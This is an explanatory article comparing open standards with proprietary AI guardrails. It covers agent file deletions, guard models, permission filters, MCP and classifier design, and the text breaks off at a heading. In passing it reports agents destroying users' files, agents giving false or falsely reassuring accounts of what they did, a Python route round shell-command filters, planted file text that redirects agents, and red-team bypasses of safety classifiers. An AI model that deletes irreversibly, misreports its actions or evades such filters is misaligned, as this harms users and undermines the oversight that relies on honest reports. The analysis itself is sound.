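# Open standards versus proprietary guardrails for AI safety

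## What guardrails and open standards are

A guardrail is any mechanism that limits what an AI system says or does. It can be behaviour that a developer trained into the model, a filter on requests or answers, or a limit on what the system may access. Many guardrails are proprietary, meaning one company designs, runs and changes them alone, usually without publishing how they work. An open standard is a published specification that anyone may implement and that people outside any single company can help maintain. The basic protocols of the internet are familiar examples.

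AI companies have mostly built their guardrails separately, so tools that do similar work can follow different safety rules or use incompatible formats. This is usually called fragmentation. Developers, researchers and standards bodies disagree about how much harm it does and whether open standards would reduce or increase that harm. The terms in this dispute are hard to pin down, so an example helps.

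### One request, five layers

Suppose an employee asks an AI agent to tidy up a team's shared drive. The drive holds duplicates, old drafts and a few files that look like clutter but are the only copies of something important. An agent is a language model connected to software tools. The model writes a tool call, such as an instruction to list a folder, and a program called the harness carries it out and returns the result to the model.

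Losing files is an ordinary risk of using AI agents. In a November 2026 case reported in Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, the law professor William Baude gave Anthropic's Claude a page-numbering job and lost his current syllabus and a year of lecture notes, though Dropbox still had the files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports of agents mishandling files. Such reports are a good guide to how agents fail, though a poor one to how often. Of the 290, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Deletion made up 39% of the identifiable operations in that group, and 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable.

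The model's trained behaviour is the first thing that can stop a bad deletion. Some developers publish a model specification, a written account of how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes almost the same case: a user asks for a desktop clean-up and the assistant deletes all the files. For a similar request about old promotional email, OpenAI wants the assistant to offer to archive the messages instead of deleting them, and to show the user a list before unsubscribing from anything. OpenAI has put the text in the public domain, so other companies can reuse it freely, but much of the training behind the behaviour stays in the company. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the document "an interface, not an implementation". Trained behaviour can also fail. In 38 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the model ignored an instruction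 from the user, and in 28 the instruction had dropped out of the model's working text after the harness compressed a long session.

A guard model is a separate AI model that classifies requests or answers as safe or unsafe. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes how guard models can screen an agent's inputs or outputs. Input guardrails check everything the agent receives, including retrieved documents. This matters on a shared drive, where an attacker can plant text in a file to redirect the agent. Output guardrails check replies and tool calls. Meta's Llama Guard sorts text into hazard categories such as those of MLCommons, an industry consortium, and other companies can use both the categories and the model. Customers of OpenAI's moderation service send text and receive a verdict, but OpenAI keeps the classifier.

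Neither would necessarily save the shared drive. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), Llama Guard's verdict on a command to erase an entire disk depends on the surrounding text, not on whether the command can be undone. A harmless request such as "Please remove the duplicates" could therefore make a destructive command appear safe.

Tool permissions limit what an agent can do, regardless of what the model writes. Zhong and colleagues compared six coding agents and found three mechanisms: policies on the harness's built-in file tools, filters on shell commands, and sandboxes, which confine commands to certain files. The agents' default settings differ a good deal.

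| Agent | Changing a file inside the project folder | Access outside the folder | Default filter on shell commands | Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks the user | Asks | About 150 rules, closed | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks to read, denies writing | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks the user | Denies | 75 rules | Optional |
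| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks the user | Denies | 122 rules | Optional |

So the same edit to the same file goes straight through in Codex CLI, OpenCode and Cursor, but waits for approval in Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Copilot. All of these mechanisms have gaps. If a filter blocks the usual delete command, the agent can delete the file with a line of Python. A sandbox does not protect the files inside it, which are the ones at risk in this task. "Fallback" means that when a command fails in the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again outside. Permissions also apply regardless of purpose, so an agent with enough access to tidy a drive can also wreck it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read a database and send email, and can therefore leak the data.

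Companies could share a lot at this layer. General languages for writing access rules already exist, such as Rego and Cedar. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists more than a dozen gateways, programs that stand between an agent and its tools and can check each call against such rules. But vendors often keep the rules and the enforcement to themselves. The contents of Claude Code's default filter are closed, and Microsoft's Foundry and Agent 365 apply their checks within Microsoft's own service.

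*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) includes a common arrangement for human confirmation, in which the harness blocks anything on a deny list, allows anything on an allow list, and sends the rest to a person. Where an action belongs depends on whether anyone can reverse it and how much damage it does if it is wrong. The harness would allow listing a folder, block wiping the drive, and require the employee's confirmation before moving 400 old drafts to an archive.

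The employee is the weak point, because frequent prompts teach people to click "approve" without reading, a habit known as approval fatigue. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Developers could agree on which actions need a person's consent and what the prompt must show, but for now each product has its own scheme. Claude Code's has five tiers, from asking about everything dangerous to asking about nothing.

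Logging comes last and prevents nothing by itself, but it lets people find out what happened. An independent record is useful because the agent's own account is unreliable. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong 68% of the time and gave a false account 11% of the time. Tools such as AgentSight and Tetragon record an agent's actions from outside its own process. OpenAI proposes in its *Model Spec* that a platform keep a structured record of the agent's agreed scope, with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time, so that the platform can audit it. If other companies adopted the same fields, an investigator could compare agents from different vendors. Some evidence would still be missing, because OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning of some models from users and developers, partly for competitive reasons.

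In July 2026 several of these layers failed or were absent at once. The investor Matt Shumer reported that an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had deleted most of the files in his Mac's home directory during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent got the path to that directory wrong and ran a delete command on the directory itself. OpenAI said such deletions happened in "a handful" of cases, when users had switched on full access and the model ran without a sandbox, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files* reports that an OpenAI engineering lead then promised changes to the model's standing instructions, a push towards safer permission modes and extra safeguards in the harness. OpenAI could decide on these measures without consulting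 anyone, and no other company had to adopt them.

### Four kinds of openness

People call a guardrail "open" for at least four reasons, and each gives outsiders something different.

The telecommunications standards body ITU-T, in its *Definition of "Open Standards"*, defines an open standard as one that is available to the public and is developed or approved, and maintained, through a "collaborative and consensus driven process." The engineers' association IEEE takes a similar view in its *Open Standards*, but also includes de facto standards, which are widely adopted before any formal body ratifies them.

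Open-source code is software that anyone may read, modify and redistribute. It is an actual program, whereas a standard is a description that many programs can satisfy. Code can be open source even if one company writes all of it and rejects every outside suggestion.

Open weights are a model's published parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has them can run and retrain the model. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) object to calling such models "open source" because developers often withhold the training data or full code needed to rebuild them from scratch. Publishing weights does not create a standard. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when a release is safe, so one company can publish a kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release.

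A published policy is a company's own rules, set out for everyone to read. OpenAI's *Model Spec* is the clearest case and the easiest to mistake for an open standard, since its licence lets anyone copy the text for any purpose. It isn't an open standard because only OpenAI's staff can directly propose or approve changes, although the company invites public comments and says it has acted on many. OpenAI issued a revision on August 18, 2026. According to its *Model Release Notes* (2026), the revision clarified the principles for teenage users and removed guidance meant for older models. A competitor that had copied the earlier text would have had to either adopt these changes or let its version diverge from OpenAI's.

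A product can be open in one of these ways and closed in another. Claude Code can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for linking AI applications to tools and data, but its default command filter is closed. A company could also build a gateway that reads every tool call in MCP format and approves or blocks it using secret criteria. That gateway would still fully comply with MCP, because the standard specifies the message format but not how to decide which calls to approve.

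A guardrail can also be open source without using a shared standard. Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit is open source, but developers write its rules in Colang, a language made for that toolkit, and would have to rewrite those rules for use elsewhere. Anyone can read the default command filters of Codex CLI, OpenCode and Gemini CLI. For custom rules, though, Codex matches the beginning of a command, OpenCode uses wildcards and Gemini uses regular expressions, a more elaborate pattern language. An administrator who wanted the same rule against bulk deletion in all three would have to write it three times.

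### Protocols and baselines

Discussions of "standards for AI safety" often conflate interoperability protocols with safety baselines. An interoperability protocol specifies how systems exchange messages. A safety baseline is a minimum requirement for behaviour, testing or safeguards that several developers share and any of them may exceed.

MCP is a protocol, so a request to delete a folder can be a valid MCP message whether or not deleting the folder is a good idea. According to a June 2026 draft posted by an individual with the IETF, the body behind many internet standards, the MCP specification contains no binding security requirements. The consultancy IntuitionLabs says that authorization under MCP is optional, and that MCP's "roots", which point a tool at particular folders, do not confine the tool to them.

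A baseline for the shared drive might be that no agent may permanently delete a user's files unless the user has confirmed the deletion or a recoverable copy exists. Two companies could meet it without sharing a message format, one by moving files to a holding area and the other by asking the user to confirm. Baselines can also cover whole models, for instance by setting a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer must apply stronger safeguards.

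Policy work draws a similar distinction. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) separate technical interoperability, which connects systems, from regulatory interoperability, which makes rules consistent across countries and organisations. They want both, but progress on one is not evidence of progress on the other, and wide adoption of a protocol can easily be mistaken for agreement about safety. The same document can involve both. For example, a protocol could require every deletion request to include a label for whether the deletion is reversible, but someone would still have to decide what an agent does when it reads the label.

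### Three kinds of unpredictability

Complaints that AI tools are unpredictable cover three separate problems.

Different tools can treat the same request differently, even when each is consistent with its own settings. For example, the table above shows that a user who moves from Gemini CLI to Cursor, and expects the new tool to ask before changing a file, will find that it does not.

The same tool can also behave differently between runs. A language model usually picks each piece of its output partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same request about the same drive may lead to archiving in one run and deletion in another. Researchers have to allow for this when they use models as judges. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) had a model grade other models' answers from 1 to 7 and used the median of five scores for each answer.

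That exercise was meant to measure a further problem, a tool departing from its developer's published rules. Guo and Wolfe, writing for OpenAI, tested the company's models on 596 prompts covering every section of the *Model Spec* that applies to text conversations. GPT-4o complied on 72% of them, GPT-5 Thinking on 89%, and GPT-5.4 Thinking, a later model, on 87%. The prompts were simple everyday ones without trickery, and none involved agents, so the figures cannot be used to estimate how often a model would break OpenAI's rules on deleting files. They do show, as OpenAI concedes, that reading a company's policy is not enough to predict how its product will behave.

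A common rule would directly address only one of these problems. If every vendor adopted "archive before deleting", their tools' stated rules would differ less, but each tool could still behave differently from one day to the next or break the rule.

### The four positions

Supporters of shared open standards argue that common protocols and safety rules would make AI tools more predictable and spare companies and users from incompatible requirements. Defenders of proprietary guardrails, including DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues at IBM in *OneShield* (2025), reply that risks and customers vary too much for the same protections to suit everyone, and that a company does better with guardrails it can fit to its own users and change quickly. Critics of standardisation warn that open standards create their own risks, including monoculture, where so many systems rely on the same component that one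 flaw affects them all. Others want developers to agree on minimum safety requirements and then build separate guardrails to meet them.

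## The case for shared open standards

In December 2025 OpenAI, its rival Anthropic and the payments company Block founded the Agentic AI Foundation to look after open standards for AI agents. OpenAI (2025) explained why at the launch: "As more agents begin handling real responsibility, the cost of fragmentation increases." Without shared conventions, the company warned, agents could split into "incompatible silos that limit portability, safety, and progress." Supporters of open standards often cite safety alongside commercial benefits in this way.

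Developers make a more practical version of the complaint. In an op-ed for DC Journal, the chief operating officer of Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, compared working with language models to living in a house where every room needs a different power adapter. She lists several incompatible parts, from the format in which a model calls a tool to the way it stores memory, and says there are "no shared safety or evaluation standards." In one example, a company finds a model that is 40% cheaper and twice as fast but would need six months to switch to it. In another, a product team wants to compare two models on cost, speed and safety but can't get like-for-like data. The first example is about portability, but the second bears on safety, because buyers need comparable data to choose the safer model.

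### Five premises

As an argument about safety, the case against fragmentation needs five premises:

1. People and companies combine many AI tools.
2. Those tools follow different rules.
3. The differences make the tools' behaviour hard to predict.
4. That unpredictability causes harm.
5. Shared standards would remove the differences that matter.

The first four are empirical. The fifth is only partly empirical, because although researchers can test whether a standard removes a difference, someone has to judge which differences matter. A children's homework helper and a hospital's clinical assistant should probably answer questions about drug doses differently, so a standard that made them match would be a mistake.

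The second premise has stronger support than the first. For the first, the Agentic AI Foundation (2025) counted more than 10,000 published servers for MCP, each of which offers tools or data to AI applications, and listed Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot among the products that use the protocol. Many products therefore accept the same format. This does not show that one person or company runs several of them side by side, although a common format would be much less useful if nobody did. For the second, three of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared asked before editing a project file, and three did not.

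The third premise does not follow from the second. Someone who uses one coding agent all day may predict its behavior well and never notice that a competitor's works differently. The differences matter when people switch tools, run several at once or let one agent hand work to another.

On the fourth, supporters mostly describe harm to the industry. Mazin Gilbert, the foundation's executive director, observed in *Why I'm Joining the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) that developers were deciding independently how agents communicate, reach tools and establish "trust and safety". He said this led to complexity for developers, higher deployment costs and slower adoption. These problems are real, but they don't cause users to lose files. GPT-5.6's deletion of a home directory doesn't show that kind of harm from differing standards either, because a mismatch between two companies' rules played no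 part in it. Better evidence would be a user who moved from an agent that asks before acting to one that doesn't, and lost work because of the change.

Whether the fifth premise holds depends on what people standardise, and the supporters of open standards want to standardise quite different things.

### What the Agentic AI Foundation maintains

The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, the nonprofit that also supports the Linux kernel and many other open-source projects. Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Bloomberg and Cloudflare backed it from the start. Its stated aim is neutral governance, so that no one company controls infrastructure its competitors depend on. Each founder contributed a project: Anthropic gave MCP; Block gave goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own machine; and OpenAI gave AGENTS.md.

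AGENTS.md is a plain text file in a software project that holds instructions for coding agents, such as how to build the program and which tests to run. OpenAI created it because its own agent, Codex, needed a predictable place to find them. Suppose a team uses three coding agents and wants none of them to touch the folder of customer records. Without a shared convention, the team has to write that instruction in three places, and sooner or later someone updates two copies and forgets the third. With AGENTS.md, all three agents read the same instruction. OpenAI says the format makes agent behaviour "far more predictable" and cites its adoption by more than 60,000 open-source projects and agent frameworks. Adoption measures popularity, but experiments could test the claim about behaviour. The file standardises what the agents read, but models may still differ in whether and how they follow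 it.

Most of the backers who spoke at the launch cited portability and growth. Cloudflare's chief technology officer wanted developers to build agents "without the fear of vendor lock-in." Google's head of open source said new technology needs shared standards to become widely adopted. Bloomberg's chief technology officer came closer to safety, promising to help extend MCP so that regulated financial firms could use it securely. Only OpenAI's representative made the whole fragmentation argument, saying that open practices would make agent development "more predictable, interoperable, and safe."

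By October 2026 the foundation had ten projects. According to the Agentic AI Foundation (2026), they include Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents; Agent Skills, a format for packaging instructions and scripts that agents can load when needed; and Open Responses, which lets a developer write a request once and send it to models from different providers. Among the newest projects, OpenSandbox, from the Chinese company Alibaba, is the closest to a guardrail. It gives developers a common way to start an isolated environment and run an agent's code inside it. This could make sandboxes easier to adopt, which would help because only two of the six coding agents in Zhong and colleagues' comparison turn one on by default. A team would still have to decide which files to let the agent access.

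### Fifty connections or fifteen

The practical argument for a protocol such as MCP is that it saves developers from writing a separate connection between every AI application and every tool. A company with five applications and ten tools, such as a calendar, a customer database and a shared drive, would otherwise need 5 × 10 = 50 connections. If they all use one protocol, each application and each tool implements it once, which makes 5 + 10 = 15 implementations. Adding an eleventh tool would then take one implementation instead of five new connections.

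For *m* applications and *n* tools, the protocol replaces *m* × *n* pieces of work with *m* + *n*. This saves (*m* − 1)(*n* − 1) − 1 pieces of work, or 35 for five applications and ten tools. The saving grows quickly as applications and tools are added, but it is zero for two applications and two tools, and a company with one application does slightly more work by adopting the protocol. The formula also assumes that every application needs every tool. If each of the five applications used only three tools, developers would need 15 custom connections, and the protocol would save nothing if all ten tools had to implement it, since that would also take 15 pieces of work.

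Fewer connections could well mean fewer unsafe ones. Each connection is a piece of code that handles passwords, passes on commands and should check what comes back. Fifteen are easier to review than fifty written by different programmers in different styles, and because the protocol is public, programmers can share code libraries and tests. When someone fixes a tool's implementation, all five applications get the fix at once.

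Having fewer pieces of code does not automatically mean fewer unsafe connections, however. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2% of all such pieces of code contain a serious flaw. The company should expect one flaw among 50 custom connections and 0.3 among 15 implementations. But there are still 50 routes from an application to a tool, and each now relies on two pieces of code, one at either end. If flaws occur independently, the chance that at least one end is faulty is 1 − 0.98², or just under 4%, so about two of the 50 routes would be unsafe instead of one. There would be fewer flaws to find, but each would affect more routes. The shared code would reduce the number of unsafe routes only if its flaw rate were below about 1%, half that of the custom code. That is plausible, because many people use and inspect popular shared code, but it doesn't follow from the count of connections.

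Cheap connections also encourage companies to make more of them. A company that would have paid for 20 custom connections may switch on all 50 once each costs next to nothing, and an agent that goes wrong can then reach more systems. Mozilla's chief operating officer acknowledges this risk in her DC Journal piece, warning that standardised access to outside systems also exposes agents to attacks, and that a compromised agent could manipulate connected systems "at scale". She proposes more openness, so that outsiders can inspect and improve the standards.

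Even perfectly secure connections would not make an agent behave well, because a delete command sent over one still deletes the file.

### Identity and consent

The US government took up agent standards out of concern about adoption. On February 17, 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns that without reliable agents that work together, innovators may face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption." NIST also wants to cement "U.S. dominance at the technological frontier," a goal with no particular connection to safety.

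*AI Agent Standards Initiative* (NIST, 2026) describes the initiative's three parts. First, NIST will write voluntary guidelines to inform industry-led standards, and will represent American interests in international standards bodies. Second, it will look for barriers to interoperable protocols, while the National Science Foundation funds work on the security of open-source ones. Third, it will research how agents prove their identity, and develop security evaluations that protocol designers can learn from and consumers can use to compare products. Those evaluations could address Mozilla's complaint about like-for-like data. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation, continues the identity work. The three parts cover how agents connect, identify themselves and resist attack, but they don't include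 a common rule on, say, when an agent may delete a user's files.

The FIDO Alliance wants a narrower standard, for proving that a person has authorised an agent. The alliance is the industry group behind passkeys, which replace passwords with similar cryptographic proof of a person's identity. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), Andrew Shikiar, the alliance's chief executive, sets three requirements. An agent must be able to prove what it is and who deployed it. Each transaction must stay within limits that a person has set. Every action must trace back to that person, who can withdraw the agent's authority at any time.

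Suppose a traveller lets an AI agent spend up to $300 on a flight on Friday. The agent receives a digital authorisation with those limits and the traveller's cryptographic signature. When the agent places an order, the airline checks the signature, price and date, and would reject an order for a $900 ticket. The limits hold even if the agent misreads the request or a malicious web page tricks it, because the airline does the checking. The scheme must be shared for an airline to verify agents from many vendors without building a separate check for each.

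Of the proposals here, this one most directly uses a common standard to prevent a harmful action, though a useless $290 ticket for the right day would still pass every check. Shikiar opens with the size of the market, citing an estimate, from McKinsey among others, that agents could handle $3 trillion to $5 trillion of transactions worldwide by 2030. He argues that merchants and banks will hold back until they can tell a genuine order from a fraudulent one.

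### Common rules and common risk reports

Faveri and colleagues, whose work Google's philanthropic arm funded, treat fragmentation mainly as a problem of laws and standards. They point to datasets of more than 200 American laws and regulations on AI and more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects. Companies can't tell which of these to follow, or whom to hire to check that they comply. Faveri and colleagues want countries to build the same standards into their regulations, which would ease trade, help new companies enter the market and, most relevant to safety, make it harder for multinationals to shop around for a lenient regulator.

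There are already 1,400 standards, so a shortage is not the problem. Faveri and colleagues recognise that anyone writing another faces a dilemma: a new approach may improve on existing standards but adds to the confusion, while copying an existing one keeps things simple but entrenches its flaws.

A proposal for machine-readable risk reports tries to get round differences in law. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want every AI system to carry a "manifest", a structured file that works like a nutrition label for computers. It would cover three subjects:

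- **Bias:** at least one overall measure of fairness and one that compares groups of people.
- **Energy:** consumption in use, under a stated task and hardware set-up, and in the final training run.
- **Data:** where the training data came from and what restrictions apply to it.

Each government could then apply its own limits to the same figures. Wasi and colleagues hope that manifests will spread as software bills of materials did. These inventories of a program's components became common after the US government made them a condition of its purchases.

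The manifest would make some risks easier to compare, but its three core subjects don't include whether an agent asks before deleting something or how a model handles a dangerous request. Wasi and colleagues also acknowledge that their main precedent, the information-security standard ISO 27001, governs how a company manages its processes, whereas a manifest has to describe how a product behaves. A model may behave differently on a prompt that nobody tried at certification.

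### Shared safety tools

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) makes a more direct safety argument than most. It is a nonprofit that builds free, open-source software for online platforms. François recounts in *Launching ROOST* that it began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $28 million and founding partners that included Discord, Google, OpenAI and Roblox. An OpenAI executive said at the time that organisations often "reinvent the wheel" by building safety tools that already exist. The social network Bluesky estimated that matching an established company's protections would take "hundreds of tools and millions of dollars".

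ROOST's products include Osprey, which applies a platform's rules to detect abuse as it happens, and Coop, a workspace for people who review reported content. ROOST's *Safety for Everyone* lists Bluesky, Discord and Matrix as users of Osprey. ROOST's *Coop 1.0* argues that large companies solve the same problems in isolation and can't share what they learn, while small ones can't afford commercial products or their own engineers.

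This case can succeed even if the third premise fails. A small platform with no working filter is dangerous even if it is predictable, and a free tool could help it without making platforms alike. Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, writes in *ROOST* that developers tend to treat safety techniques as "a guarded competitive advantage rather than a shared good", and that the tools are worse when the people who depend on them can't see how they work.

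In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard model in two sizes that reads a developer's policy and classifies messages under it (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* presents the model as a remedy for closed systems that "concentrate risk", and counts it as an advantage that users needn't adopt OpenAI's rules. Two forums could therefore run identical copies of the model under different rules, one banning all talk of drug use and the other making an exception for advice on reducing harm.

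Giada Pistilli and Lucie-Aimée Kaffee go further in Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025). They argue that "safety cannot scale if it remains proprietary" and point out that the policies behind OpenAI's safety systems are still private. They want shared categories of risk, open benchmarks and public registries of safeguards, partly because they fear that when a handful of companies write the rules, the same blind spots turn up everywhere. This concern about too little variety among the people who write rules is in tension with the fragmentation argument.

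Openness has not reduced the number of guard models either. Chang, Jernite and Shen list families from Google, Meta, Nvidia, Zentropi and Alibaba's Qwen in *Open Collaboration in Action*, and accept that no single model suits every safety context. A year later, the choice had grown enough that Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026) published advice on picking one in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*. Tech Policy Press' *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* had already warned that too much customisation could bring fragmentation back.

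A shared policy might not be enough either. ROOST's *Does a Model Follow Your Rules?* (2026) invited people to bring a set of rules they knew well and a few examples to a workshop in October 2026. The plan was to run the same material through several open models and see where the models disagreed with the participants and with each other. If two models apply the same rule differently, platforms that use them would treat their users differently even after agreeing on the rule's exact wording.

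## The case for proprietary guardrails

If two models can respond differently to the same rule, a guardrail that works well for one may work badly for the other. Defenders of proprietary guardrails see this as a reason for each company to build its own. They argue that a single owner can fit a guardrail to its model, update it quickly and take responsibility when it fails. They also argue that keeping the guardrail private prevents attackers from practising on a copy.

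Two guard systems, one closed and one open, make these arguments easier to test. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are guard models that only Anthropic can change. They are named after their "constitutions", written rules about what to allow and what to block, which Anthropic uses to produce training examples. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is open, so anyone can inspect and attack it on their own computers.

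### Fitting the guardrail to the model

The owner of a model can use information that nobody else has. As a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at every step. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads these numbers directly. For the activations *ψ* at one point in an answer, the probe calculates

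*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

where *W* is a list of learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The probe costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. For Google's open model Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), against about 8 billion for a small separate guard model.

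In Anthropic's full system, the probe scores every exchange while the model is answering. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, also scores the exchange. The system then combines the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe, to determine whether to block. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

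Only the developer of a closed model, such as Sonnet 4.5, can build a probe-based guardrail for it, because outside companies can't see the model's activations. A probe trained on another model wouldn't help. One trained on Sonnet 4.5, for example, would be useless on one of OpenAI's models, whose activations mean different things.

Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, went further and had the model itself check for misuse. After each of Claude's answers, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude reports whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, what kind of harm it is and how urgently a person should look at it. Claude has already processed the conversation, so this takes only a few more tokens. On Claude Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, at a false-positive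 rate of 1%. If one conversation in a thousand deserved a flag, a million conversations would produce 780 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones, which is tolerable for ranking cases for review but not for blocking. Zhang and colleagues report that the method has found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods missed.

A company can also fit its guardrails to different users. Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same underlying model, but Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Mythos has fewer. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

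All this shows that fit is useful, but it is less clear that fit makes a guardrail safer. Before adding the probe, Cunningham and colleagues tested a similar two-stage system made only of separate classifiers. They hired red-teamers, people who try to break a system so that its owner can fix it, and counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions. The red-teamers found five such attacks in 569,000 attempts on the system without a probe, and one in 198,000 attempts on the system with it. At the earlier rate, they would have found between one and two in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be luck. The saving is much clearer, since the probe cut computing costs about eightfold.

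The separate classifiers also seem fairly portable. Cunningham and colleagues compared a system guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with one guarding Claude Opus 4, and argued that the change of model made little difference because robustness depends mainly on the classifier. They published their method, so another developer could train a probe for its own model. Open guardrails can also be tailored to a product. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a platform can include its own definitions and thresholds in the policy it writes for the model, which partly answers IBM's objection to uniform protections.

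### How fast one owner can move

Defenders of central control often cite Moxie Marlinspike's argument about messaging apps. In *Reflections* (2016), writing as moxie0, he explained why his encrypted messenger, Signal, would not let other people's servers join its network. Email is federated, meaning that many independent providers exchange messages under a common protocol. Marlinspike argued that once a protocol is federated, it becomes very hard to change. Engineers had spent 20 years trying to move the internet to a second version of its basic protocol, with limited success. WhatsApp, by contrast, had brought end-to-end encryption to more than a billion users "with a single software update", while his own email remained unencrypted.

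Marlinspike argues that optional extensions do not solve this problem. The messaging protocol XMPP allows plenty of them, but nobody can have a video call with a person whose app doesn't support video. A shared format for safety verdicts could have a similar problem. If a new kind of misuse appeared, one company could add a category for it to its own guardrails overnight, but a new category in a shared format would do little until most vendors recognised it.

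The Matrix project, which maintains an open protocol for federated messaging, replied in *On privacy versus freedom* (2020). It conceded that its team, which had earlier built a centralised system, needed about six times as long to give Matrix the same features. It also acknowledged that changing a federated protocol means publishing a specification, supporting gradual migration and persuading everyone to upgrade. But Matrix denied that this made it slow to release features, saying "we can and do go just as fast as the centralised alternatives."

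It made one exception, for encryption by default, which it was still finishing. This is awkward, because encryption was the feature Marlinspike had used nearly four years earlier to show the advantage of central control. But *On privacy versus freedom* defends open networks mainly on the grounds of freedom. Their users can choose their app, run their own server and leave a provider they distrust without losing touch with their friends, while users of a closed network have to trust its owner's values indefinitely.

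Other critics disputed how much Marlinspike's examples prove. Gultsch, in *An Objection to ‘The ecosystem is moving’*, pointed out that nobody wants to abandon the Web, even though it runs on HTTP, one of the protocols Marlinspike called frozen. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2016) replied that fast updates don't need centralised messaging, because a "single auto-updated software source suffices." On that view, fast updates depend on one party being able to push out new code, whoever runs the servers. Marlinspike was not arguing for secrecy, and thought open-source software gave users of a central service almost as much control as federation, since they could set up an alternative if the owner made terrible changes.

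His argument also applies better to protocols than to safety baselines. Messaging apps have to be compatible with one another, so one outdated app holds back everyone who messages its user. Guardrails mostly don't have this problem. Anthropic can tighten a classifier on Claude without waiting for OpenAI, and a shared minimum that companies may exceed would not stop it. Slow standards bodies are a more serious obstacle when the minimum itself is wrong.

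Anthropic's record in 2026 shows how fast a single owner can move. It released Fable 5 on June 9 with classifiers for several risky subjects, including frontier AI development. The safeguards for frontier AI development initially interfered with some answers without notifying the user. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and other researchers were angry too. By June 11, the company had replaced the silent version with one that hands such requests to a less capable model, according to the changelog in its *System Card* (2026). Anthropic fixed the mistake quickly, but it had also been free to make it without consulting anyone.

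On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It announced a new classifier on June 30, 18 days after the order. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests than before.

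Improving the biology classifier took even longer. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 7, 2026) describes several weeks of work in which staff rewrote the classifier's constitution, consulted experts, produced new training data, and retrained and tested the classifier. After the update, Fable passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model.

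The owner of a proprietary guardrail can change a request-routing rule in a couple of days, but changing a trained classifier can take weeks. An open model that reads its rules from a document may be quicker. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that users of gpt-oss-safeguard can update their rules and deploy the changes in hours. However, they can't fix a weakness in the model itself that way, and if OpenAI publishes a better version, it can't make everyone install it.

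### One owner to answer for failures

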